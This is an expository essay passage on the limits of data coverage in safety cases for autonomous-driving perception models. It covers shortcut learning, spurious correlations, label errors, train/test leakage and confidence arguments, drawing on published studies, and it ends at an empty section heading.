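All searches of existing images share a more basic limit. Even a method that ignores L can inherit its gaps, because the team used L to decide which images to collect. In the two-teams example, none of the 2,400 images shows a hand-held sign on a country road at night, so even a perfect search of them would not discover that the detector misses such signs. Zhang and colleagues had a mild version of this problem, with too few examples of cars behind trees to tell whether such cars were a weakness. They acknowledge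 that the coverage of the evaluation data limits what a search can find, and that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

Some newer methods let a program choose its own tests. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) forms a hypothesis about which feature a model relies on, generates images with and without that feature, and revises the hypothesis if the model's scores don't match its predictions. The benchmark consists of 130 models with a planted dependence on some feature. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) argues that people's cognitive biases limit which failures they find. It trains a program to adapt to the model under test and ask increasingly difficult questions about images, but the images still come from a given data set. An agent that generates images can test conditions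 missing from the collected data, but only those that it proposes and its image generator can depict realistically.

A team preparing a safety case could combine these approaches by recording ordinary drives without reference to L, searching the errors for slices, and testing each suspected weakness on fresh images. It would then add the confirmed attributes to L and count the cells again. It should also track how many attributes each search added. If several searches by different people and methods have added nothing, the team has some evidence for the second premise, whereas a coverage count could never provide any. If every search has added something, the team should expect the next one to as well.

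## Spurious correlations that full coverage does not remove

Even if a team completes its list and fills every cell with correctly labelled images, the model could still learn the wrong rule from them. Coverage depends on how many images each cell contains and does not limit which features of those images the model uses.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once they moved the shapes, because it had learnt positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons were smaller) all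 gave the right answer in the original pictures, so testing on a random held-out part of the same data could not have revealed which rule the network used.

### Two signs and two backgrounds

Suppose a team trains a model to tell stop signs from give-way signs and lists the background as an attribute. It has 10,000 images:

| | Town | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4,750 | 250 |
| Give-way sign | 250 | 4,750 |

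The data are complete with k = 250. But a model that ignored the sign and predicted "stop" in town and "give way" in the country would classify 9,500 images correctly, scoring 95% overall and 0% in the two small cells. A model that used the sign but misclassified 6% of the images in every cell would score only 94%, so training that minimises the average error would favour the background rule.

Collecting more images in the same way would not help, because the correlation between sign and background would still be 0.9, as it is in this table. With 100,000 images, the small cells would contain 2,500 each and the background rule would still score 95%. If the team kept only 250 images in each cell, the correlation would be zero and the background rule would score 50%, but the data would be no more complete than before.

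With 250 images in each small cell, testers can still score the cells separately and see that the background rule fails. If those cells were empty, the rule would score 100%, and no test on these data could distinguish it from the correct rule.

They will do this only if the background is on their list. Suppose they had listed light and weather instead, and the backgrounds were mixed in the same proportions under all conditions. The background rule would then score 95% by day and by night, in rain and in dry weather, and for both signs, so testing cell by cell would not reveal the problem.

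### Shortcuts on listed attributes

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a real version of this example, called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. They also trained a model to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men.

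Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which chooses the model h that minimises

max over cells c of L_c(h),

where L_c(h) is the average loss on the images in cell c.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Smallest cell | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 1,387 (blond men) |
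| Ordinary training: average accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Ordinary training: worst cell | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO: worst cell | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped early: average accuracy | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early: worst cell | 86.0% | 88.3% |

The CelebA result is more troubling for a claim of coverage. A cell with 1,387 images would pass most minimum counts, but the ordinary model got most of the test images in its worst cell wrong. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports that blond men are typically the worst cell.

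Group DRO alone did not improve results on CelebA because the network had memorised almost every training image, including the rare ones, which left hardly any training loss to reduce. It worked once the researchers stopped training early or penalised large weights. Early stopping lowered average accuracy by three or four points, so a team using it would have to check that its model still met its overall target.

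Two shortcuts can also reinforce each other. UrbanCars is a benchmark of composed images in which city cars usually appear against a city background beside a city object, such as a traffic light, and country cars usually appear with the rural equivalents. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a standard network was 98.5% accurate on images like its training data. Accuracy was 8 percentage points lower when only the background conflicted with the car, 10 points lower when only the object did, and 61 points lower when both did. Accuracy on the worst combination of car, background and object was 20.0%. Testers who varied one feature at a time would have badly underestimated how much accuracy drops when both conflict with the car.

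When given a hand-written list of the shortcuts, the paper's method raised accuracy in the worst cell to 94.1%. Most alternatives that did not use such a list stayed below 33%, although one reached 88.5%. A team can therefore do much to counter a shortcut it has already identified.

A good score for a cell depends on which images the cell contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested models after changing the make-up of the rarest group, such as which bird species it included. One earlier method's accuracy on the worst group fell by about 34.7%.

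### Shortcuts on unlisted attributes

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on shortcuts that nobody had listed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave 0.861.

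A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when each hospital's images were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. A separate network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

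To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied how it was divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

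As the data became more uneven, the model scored higher on images from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on images from elsewhere. In the most uneven set, a rule that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone would have an AUC of about 0.76, higher than the model trained on balanced data achieved from the X-rays. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is clear for both uneven sets and absent for the balanced one.

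A team might have thought to list the hospital, but would have been less likely to list the scanner. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency patients from ward patients with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers later learnt that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one kind stored its images with the colours inverted. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

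DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined models whose developers had taken COVID-positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers rebuilt such a model, and it lost half of its predictive performance when tested on images from Spanish hospitals. A model trained on the Spanish images, which came from a single region, showed a similar drop on the original images.

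### The same data, different rules

Shortcuts can also vary between models trained on identical data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted how it would rank on the pixelated images.

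The same thing happened with ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease. Their scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were fewer of these images, but that would not explain all of the extra variation.

In the two-sign example, the model learns the background rule because it has a lower average error than a fallible reading of the sign. In an underspecified problem, the rules fit the available data equally well, and which one the model learns depends on accidents of training. Both problems can occur even when the data cover every cell on the list.

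### Evidence from current models

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) gives an example of a test that a shortcut can pass. The researchers retrained DrivoR, a system that plans a car's path directly from camera images, to use stored information from earlier drives at the same place instead of images of the scene under test. The planner could know the road layout and how busy the place usually was, but could not see the current traffic.

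| Test | With cameras | With memories only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM (first version) | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 |
| RealEngine tests with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 |

NAVSIM scores a four-second planned path on collisions, progress and similar measures. The planner receives the car's initial speed and acceleration, which often show that the human driver was already braking. This information and a memory of the crossing ahead are usually enough to continue the manoeuvre safely. Bench2Drive uses longer routes that start from a standstill, and the planner's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later.

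These results show that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a planner responds to traffic, though they do not show that planners with cameras ignore it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) raises a similar doubt about planners built on vision-language models, which process both images and text. The usual driving measures cannot show whether these planners' better scores come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language.

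General vision-language models also rely on misleading context. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this weakness with the MM-SpuBench benchmark, on which Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.8% and the older LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 59.7%. After further training to remove spurious associations, they scored 88.7% and 78.3%.

### Shortcuts introduced by synthetic images

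Suppose the stop sign team has real photographs of other signs in heavy rain but none of stop signs. It generates 400 images of stop signs in heavy rain, which raises the count for that cell from 0 to 400. But every heavy-rain image with traces of the generator shows a stop sign. A model could learn to detect stop signs by those traces and miss the stop signs in real photographs, which have none. If the test images came from the same generator, the model would still pass.

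*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) found this kind of failure in models that learn new classes in stages. At each stage, the models trained on real images of the new classes and synthetic images of the old ones. They could still tell the old classes apart when choosing only among classes from the same stage, but when choosing among all classes, they assigned most real images of old classes to the newest group, the only one with real training images.

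The artefacts that create a spurious correlation can be very small. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) trained object detectors on images made by pasting objects onto backgrounds, and found that subtle artefacts around the pasted edges made the detectors much worse. Training on several copies of the same scene, with the edges blended differently in each, improved average precision by 8 points because the edges were no longer a useful cue.

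A model can also learn the wrong shapes from generated images. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) added generated images to help a network recognise rare types of land use. The generator drew rivers as wide and broken, while the real ones were narrow and continuous, and the network became worse at finding rivers. The study kept the amount of training fixed, so generated images might still help a network that is trained for longer.

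Synthetic images may add little even when they have no visible faults. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that synthetic images that were correct and resembled the real data tended to be easier to classify than real ones. A team that fills a heavy-rain cell with such images may raise the image count without adding the difficult cases it needs.

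### What the countermeasures achieve

Balancing the cells removes the reward for using a listed shortcut. In the two-sign example, the team could discard 9,000 images or give each image in the small cells 19 times the weight. Zech and colleagues' balanced set shows that this can close the gap between hospitals. But balancing does not always work, and adding data can create a new imbalance. *When More is Less* (2023) combined four collections of chest X-rays and found that in 43% of settings, a model trained on two hospitals had lower accuracy for its worst group than a model trained on one. This happened even though adding the second hospital's data made the training set more like the test set.

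Counterfactual tests change one feature and keep everything else the same, which gives direct evidence of whether a model uses that feature, but testers have to decide which feature to change. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, swapping the background changed 22.9% of the standard network's answers, but only 1.0% of the answers from the model trained with the shortcut list. DeGrave and colleagues took a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray and swapped their small left/right markers. The marker from the positive image multiplied the model's odds of COVID for the negative image by about a million, a far larger effect than that of most random patches of the same size.

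Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, can suggest possible spurious correlations. DeGrave and colleagues first noticed the markers on attribution maps. Slice discovery and automated searches such as *SPELUNKA* (2026) can suggest others. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracted recognisable concepts from inside driving models and found that correlations without a clear causal basis often affected their predictions. Attribution maps can also be falsely reassuring. In Zech and colleagues' study, most regions of an X-ray were enough alone to identify the hospital, so a map that highlighted the lungs would not prove that the model was relying on signs of disease.

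Data from new sites expose shortcuts that are specific to the old ones, as the Indiana and Spanish X-rays did, but not shortcuts that work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a model that used these cues could keep some of its accuracy there. When Löwens and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data and tested the camera-based planner only on Pittsburgh, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. That makes memorised locations an unlikely explanation for its performance, but a planner could still pass a test in a new city without responding to traffic.

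*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) explains that if a correlation holds in every setting where developers collected data, no statistic computed from those data can distinguish it from a cause. The paper therefore uses physics to judge which objects could matter to the car's path, and treats heavy reliance on anything else as spurious.

Developers can also test the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the data contain that shortcut. A network that fails to separate them rules out only the cue it was built to detect. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID X-rays, but found neither shortcut in three sets that medical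 professionals had curated.

### Claims about the data and claims about the model

The AMLAS claim that the data make it possible to create a good model can still be true after a shortcut is discovered. Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training on 4,795 bird images to produce a model with 60.0% accuracy in its worst cell, but another model trained on the same images reached 86.0%. If the requirement were 80% in every cell, the data would be sufficient, although the model from ordinary training would fail.

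To find out which rule a model has learnt, the team needs to test it on verification data in which the suspected cue does not predict the answer, and break down the results by cell. In the two-sign example, 250 verification images in each cell would be enough to expose the background rule. The result would support a claim only about that model and that cue, because the model might still rely on something that nobody had varied.

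The team would also have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the model, including after each round of new data from vehicles on the road. D'Amour and colleagues trained their 50 networks on the same data with the same code, yet one network's good result on pixelated images would have been a poor predictor of another's.

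## Label errors and overlap between training and test data

Testing cell by cell can expose a shortcut only if the test labels are right and the test images are not copies or near-copies of training images. Researchers have found label errors and such overlap in public data sets that developers of driving systems use heavily.

A labelling mistake can undermine a coverage claim through the training set, the test set or the grid of cells. Suppose a labeller overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing on a rainy night. In the training set, the missing box trains the detector to treat that person as background. In the test set, a correct detection counts as a false alarm and a missed detection is not counted. In the grid, tagging the image "dusk" instead of "night" makes the count for rainy nights one too low and the count for rainy dusk one too high. These errors can be large. For example, only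 42% of CLIP's tags for young people near railway lines were right.

### Errors that labellers and detectors share

Suppose the test images show 1,000 pedestrians. The labellers miss 30 of them, and the detector misses the same 30 and 20 others. Testers can compare the detector's output only with the 970 labels, so

measured recall = 950 / 970 = 97.9%,

true recall = 950 / 1,000 = 95.0%.

The detector misses 50 people, but the test reveals only 20 of them. If the requirement were 97%, the detector would pass when it should fail.

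A second detector might find the 30 unlabelled pedestrians and miss only the other 20. Its true recall would be 98.0%, but its measured recall would still be 97.9%, and the testers would count those 30 detections as false. A team that chose between the two detectors by test score would pick the worse one.

More generally, if labellers miss a share m of the pedestrians and the measured recall is R, the true recall lies between

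(1 − m)R and (1 − m)R + m.

The lower figure applies if the detector misses everyone the labellers missed, and the upper figure applies if it finds them all. With m = 3%, a team needs a measured recall of 97.9% to be sure of a true recall of 95%. With m = 10%, even a measured recall of 100% guarantees a true recall of only 90%.

Labellers and detectors are likely to make the same mistakes because both struggle with people who appear small, dark or partly hidden. A detector trained on the labellers' work also learns from their omissions.

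### How often labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular data sets of images, text and sound. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of sketches. The researchers used a program to flag suspicious labels, and crowd workers then checked the flagged examples.

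For ImageNet the figure was 6%. But when experts looked at a sample of the pictures that the program had not flagged, they judged 16% of those labels wrong too, usually because a second label fitted the picture as well. Including these brings the total to about 20%, so the program had found less than a third of the errors.

Northcutt and colleagues also ranked 34 models on the ImageNet pictures whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. The model that ranked first with the original, wrong labels fell to 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn to reproduce labellers' systematic mistakes. The reversal may be exaggerated, because ResNet-50, a similar network to ResNet-18, helped to flag the pictures and proposed the corrected labels. On the full test set, correcting the labels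 hardly changed the ranking.

Missing boxes are the main problem in driving data. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded in Karlsruhe in 2011. The original labellers had marked 896 pedestrians. Counting only clear cases of a reasonable size, the researchers found 97 more with no box and 109 with a badly misplaced box. By their measure, at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or misplaced.

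Their study also gives a rough idea of how often detectors share such errors. There were 330 missing or misplaced labels under a somewhat broader count. The detectors YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN proposed boxes for at most 186 and 260 of these, respectively, so they overlooked at least 44% and 21%. If the detector in the recall example overlooked 44% of the 30 unlabelled pedestrians instead of all of them, its true recall would be 96.7%.

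Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, then relabelled four data sets. Experts searched 500 or 600 images from each for objects that the old and new labels had missed:

| Data set | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels | Large, clear objects missing originally, relative to the number of original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (streets) | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
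| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

The 41.5% figure for KITTI overstates the labellers' mistakes because they left some regions unlabelled on purpose. The last column is a better guide to clear errors. However, the minimum size excludes distant pedestrians, and detecting them matters when a car is moving fast.

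On KITTI, RT-DETR, which was trained on the original labels, fell from an average precision of 78.5% to 27.3% with the new labels. Grounding DINO, a general model that looks for whatever objects a user names, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. RT-DETR had apparently learnt which objects KITTI's labellers tended to leave out, whether by mistake or by policy. On Cityscapes, all six detectors scored higher with the new labels, so errors in a test set can also make a detector look worse than it is.

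### Labels drawn by other models

Abbaspour and colleagues describe driving-data pipelines in which a network uses cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) to draw the bounding boxes, other software checks them, and people verify the difficult scenes.

Grounding DINO's results suggest that a general model's labels need a lot of checking. Its average precision, measured against the new labels, was 39% on KITTI, 44% on Cityscapes, 52% on COCO and 74% on Pascal VOC. Average precision penalises loose boxes and false detections as well as missed objects, so these figures are not the shares of objects found. A network built for labelling street scenes would probably do better.

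Automatic labelling makes it more likely that the training and test data contain the same errors. If one model labels both, the detector learns to ignore whatever that model misses, and the test does not count those misses as errors. Labelling with lidar reduces this risk when the detector under test uses only a camera, because lidar can pick up a pedestrian who is barely visible in the camera image.

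Lidar labels can mark objects that the camera can barely see. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses vision-language models to look for bad labels, found 39 genuine errors in its KITTI test data, and some were boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. Removing these boxes is reasonable when scoring a camera-based detector, but a pedestrian hidden behind a van is still a hazard to the car.

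### What checking can establish

Having several people label each example helps, but it matters how they settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images by Krause and others, in which three specialists decided each label first by majority vote and then by adjudication, which meant discussing the case until they settled it. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. One plausible reason is that a specialist who is alone in noticing a faint lesion can be outvoted, but can point it out to the others in a discussion.

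Adding annotators does not help if they are asked a poor question. In the 2025 KITTI study, 11 people answered "Is the object a pedestrian?" for each proposed box. This quicker method introduced several hundred errors, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality corrections can add more errors than they remove. They got better results by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and by collecting more answers when people disagreed. This took about 78 seconds of work per box instead of 38, excluding the time to draw the box.

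Annotators also cannot vote on an object that no one has marked. In the 2026 study, at least 11 people judged each object, but only if someone had first put a point on it. This helps explain why the new labels still missed between 4% and 12% of objects.

Error detection tools compare a detector's output with the labels and send the disagreements to a person. The 2026 study tested three such tools on real errors and found that a simpler method, reviewing the detections that matched no label in order of confidence, beat all of them. At its best trade-off, this method found 44% to 62% of the errors, depending on the data set. Reviewing every unmatched detection found at least 98%, but required checking about 56 detections for each real error on KITTI and about 256 on Pascal VOC. These tools are a good way to use a limited budget for corrections, but they cannot show how many errors remain because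 they start from what a detector found.

Re-checking a random sample of labels can estimate how many errors remain. Suppose a team has 50,000 labels, re-checks 1,000 chosen at random and finds 20 wrong. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. This is a sound basis for a claim about the whole set if the checkers are more accurate than the original labellers, since they cannot count errors that they also make. To estimate missing labels, the checkers also have to search whole images. The stop sign developers checked a random sample of boxes, so they could not find signs that had no box.

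The estimate is a poor guide to label errors in rare cells. Suppose that only 100 of the 50,000 labels belong to partly hidden signs in fog at night, and that half of them are wrong. The sample of 1,000 has a 36% chance of containing none of those 50 errors. If it contains one or two, they will look like part of the ordinary 2%. The team could instead draw 30 labels from that cell, but even if all 30 were right, as many as eight of the 100 could still be wrong at the same confidence level. With so few labels, the team should check them all.

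### Test images from familiar streets

Perfect labels would not make a test meaningful if the training set contained nearly the same images. Hawkins and colleagues use "data leakage" for letting the development process see the internal test data. Leakage can also happen when nobody looks at a test image, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. A team that assigns frames to the training and test sets at random will put many near-copies on both sides. The leakage rate is

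L = (test images with a near-duplicate in the training set) / (all test images).

For *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of computer hardware, L was 0.75 with a random split and zero when the researchers kept near-duplicates on the same side of the split. Near-duplicates also distort coverage, because a cell with 100 images of rain at night passes a minimum count of 100 even if all the images come from one minute of one drive.

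Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, used Volvo's Cirrus data to measure the effect of leakage. They trained a detector on five recorded sequences and tested it on two others, then swapped a growing share of the test images into the training set. Mean average precision rose from 0.49 with no leakage to 0.60 when a tenth of the test images had leaked, and to 0.84 when all of them had. Perfect results on the leaked tenth alone would raise the score by only about 0.05, so training on the leaked images probably also helped the detector with other images from the same sequences.

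They then split KITTI's public training images 70/30 and found 851 pairs of images across the split that were indistinguishable by a standard measure of visual similarity. Cirrus had none. The overlap is in their own split, not KITTI's official test set, but a team that split the images the same way would have the same problem.

KITTI validation images have also appeared in the training data of a system's component. Some systems locate cars in three dimensions by first running a separate network that estimates depth. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020) found in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* that 1,226 of the 3,769 images commonly used to validate such systems (32.5%) had been in the depth network's training data. The stop sign detector has a similar risk because its developers started from a truck's network, so they would have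 to compare their verification images with that network's training images as well as their own.

Training and test data from separate drives can also overlap if the drives pass the same places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined models that draw a map of the nearby road from sensor data such as camera images. In nuScenes, a data set from Boston and Singapore, 85.5% of test samples were within five metres of a training sample, as were 41.9% in Argoverse 2, a data set from six American cities. When the researchers divided each data set by location instead, one leading model's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. With the original nuScenes split, one model correctly drew road edges that no camera could see.

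Leakage can also mislead a team about whether it needs more data. Using four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised a model's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the geographic one. A team relying on a learning curve from the original split would have had reason to keep adding frames, even though they hardly helped in new places.

The original splits kept each drive in one set, which is reasonable for detecting moving objects because the same car is unlikely to be in the same place on another day. Stop signs do not move, so a sign detector needs the stricter separation.

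### Does separating the places solve it?

The latest evidence concerns NAVSIM, the planning benchmark on which a planner with only memories of a place scored almost as well as one with cameras. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained planners on the original training set and on one separated by location, then compared them on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had seen:

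| Planner | Score: original training set | Score: geographic training set | Scenes scoring zero: original | Scenes scoring zero: geographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The last two columns matter more for safety. DrivoR's average fell by less than four points, but its complete failures doubled. Differences between the training sets other than location could explain part of the loss. The planner without sensors cannot recognise a place, so its result suggests that this part is small. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

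These results weaken the case that Löwens and colleagues made against memorised locations. They left Pittsburgh out of DrivoR's training data and saw no drop in performance, in a test that included artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other planners, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Poh's team leaves open whether re-rendering hides the effect.

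Geographic splits are easy to make and remove a large known bias, but they don't guarantee that training and test data are independent. Simonelli and colleagues retrained the depth network without any image taken within 200 metres of the detection data. For one system, the gap between validation and official test scores on the easiest cars shrank from 17.6 points to 9.9, still well above the three to five points typical of methods without a depth network. They suspect the gap remains large because streets in the same city look alike. Holding out whole cities is a harder test, and it lowered the mapping models' scores further.

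How far apart the training and test locations should be depends on the ODD. A car sold across a country has to cope with streets that its developers never recorded, so its verification data should come from such streets. A shuttle that runs on one fixed route may legitimately benefit from remembering it, so testing on that route is relevant. Its developers should worry more about recent changes to the route, such as a new stop sign. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a data set called KITScenes that covers both cases. It keeps test drives at least 50 metres from the training and validation drives, and has separate groups of scenes in which the road changed after it was mapped.

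## Assurance deficits and confidence arguments

A team can test on new streets, re-check its labels and count the images in every cell, and still not know how its detector behaves in some conditions. Safety engineers call this an assurance deficit, meaning a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a claim. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to handle such gaps in a safety case, and AMLAS uses it for the argument about data.

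### Two arguments instead of one

They were responding to safety cases that mixed claims about a system, such as "the pump stops when the line is blocked", with claims about why to trust the evidence, such as "the testers followed the procedure". The writers of these cases included anything that might bear on safety, sometimes "just in case". The arguments became long and rambling, and reviewers could easily overlook their weak points.

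Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues split the argument of a safety case in two. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and its parts that bear directly on the chain of causes leading to a hazard. The *confidence argument* explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. For example, engineers who cite a test report to show that software is safe may have tested the wrong version, or the results may have been corrupted before the analysis. These possibilities are reasons to doubt the report rather than causes of a hazard, so they belong in the confidence argument.

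The two arguments meet at assurance claim points (ACPs), which engineers draw as small black rectangles on the links of a GSN diagram. There are three kinds, because a link can assert three different things:

| Kind of assertion | What the author asserts | Example for the stop sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The sub-claims, if true, are enough to support the claim above them | A detector that meets its target in every listed condition meets it throughout the ODD |
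| Context | The cited document or assumption is appropriate here and trustworthy | The list of conditions describes the roads where the car will drive |
| Solution | The evidence is appropriate for the claim and trustworthy | The test results show that the detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames |

Evidence can be trustworthy without being appropriate, and the reverse is also possible. An accurate count of images is poor evidence that a detector works. A well-designed road test is the right kind of evidence, but it is worthless if the results came from an older model. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues want a separate argument for each property, partly because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue and could otherwise get all the attention.

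The number of ACPs grows quickly. The paper's example argument, for a hypothetical insulin pump, has five at the top level, and partially expanding one branch adds five more. The paper acknowledges that a large project may have to focus on the assertions behind its most important risk reductions. ACPs are still used, for example in the safety case for frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

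### What a confidence argument has to show

For an asserted inference, the 2011 pattern has three claims:

1. Credible support exists for the assertion.
2. The team has identified the assurance deficits in it.
3. The deficits that remain are acceptable.

To support the third claim, the team assesses, for each deficit, whether significant counter-evidence is likely to exist and how sensitive the safety argument is to the gap. For example, if nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, the team has to judge how likely an analysis would be to find one, and how much of the safety argument would fail if it did.

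In the insulin pump example, engineers worry that a word processor may have corrupted the design document. They argue that counter-evidence is unlikely because users have reported no such faults. They also argue that the safety case is insensitive to the problem, because tests of the pump itself would reveal a discrepancy.

The paper is inconsistent about whether a team needs both arguments. The text describes showing both, but the diagram requires only "at least 1-of-2". Under the looser rule, a team could accept a gap because it had seen no bad results, even if a bad result would invalidate the safety case. Low sensitivity is the stronger argument because it holds whatever the missing evidence would have shown. A lack of reported problems means little unless someone was in a position to notice and report them.

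No team can close every gap, so Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues say that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk. Experts judge this risk from the likelihood that the assertion is false and the damage to the safety argument if it is. For example, a carmaker might spend much longer on a deficit concerning heavy rain than on one concerning its word processor. The method is qualitative, and they leave it to others to quantify confidence.

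### What the data argument does in AMLAS

In AMLAS, verification directly supports the claim that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements. This claim cites the three data sets as context, and Hawkins and colleagues attach the data argument there, at an assurance claim point (ACP).

The data argument therefore gives a reason to trust the safety argument but does not itself reduce risk. Suppose two manufacturers install identical detectors in identical cars, but one has lost its records of the training data. The cars are equally dangerous on the same roads, but a regulator has less reason to trust the safety case of the manufacturer without records. For the same reason, excellent data cannot offset a failed test, such as when the detector finds signs in only 90% of frames and the requirement is 95%.

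Collecting more data can reduce risk, because a detector trained on more rain images may miss fewer signs in the rain. But this improvement should appear in the test results, which the safety argument already includes. A safety case that also treated "the data are sufficient" as a safeguard would count the same improvement twice.

Verification data need different treatment, because the safety argument relies directly on the test results. AMLAS covers verification data and training data in the same claim, which it attaches to context, although it also has testers justify their choice of test data in a verification log. Teams would make the reliance on test results clearer by attaching the argument about verification data to those results, as an asserted solution.

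The AMLAS data pattern also covers only part of the 2011 confidence pattern. Its sub-claims give reasons to think that the data are sufficient, but none states that the team has identified the deficits or that those remaining are acceptable. The accompanying text requires developers to justify discrepancies and state uncertainties, but a team that fills in only the diagram could leave these out.

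### Heavy rain worked through

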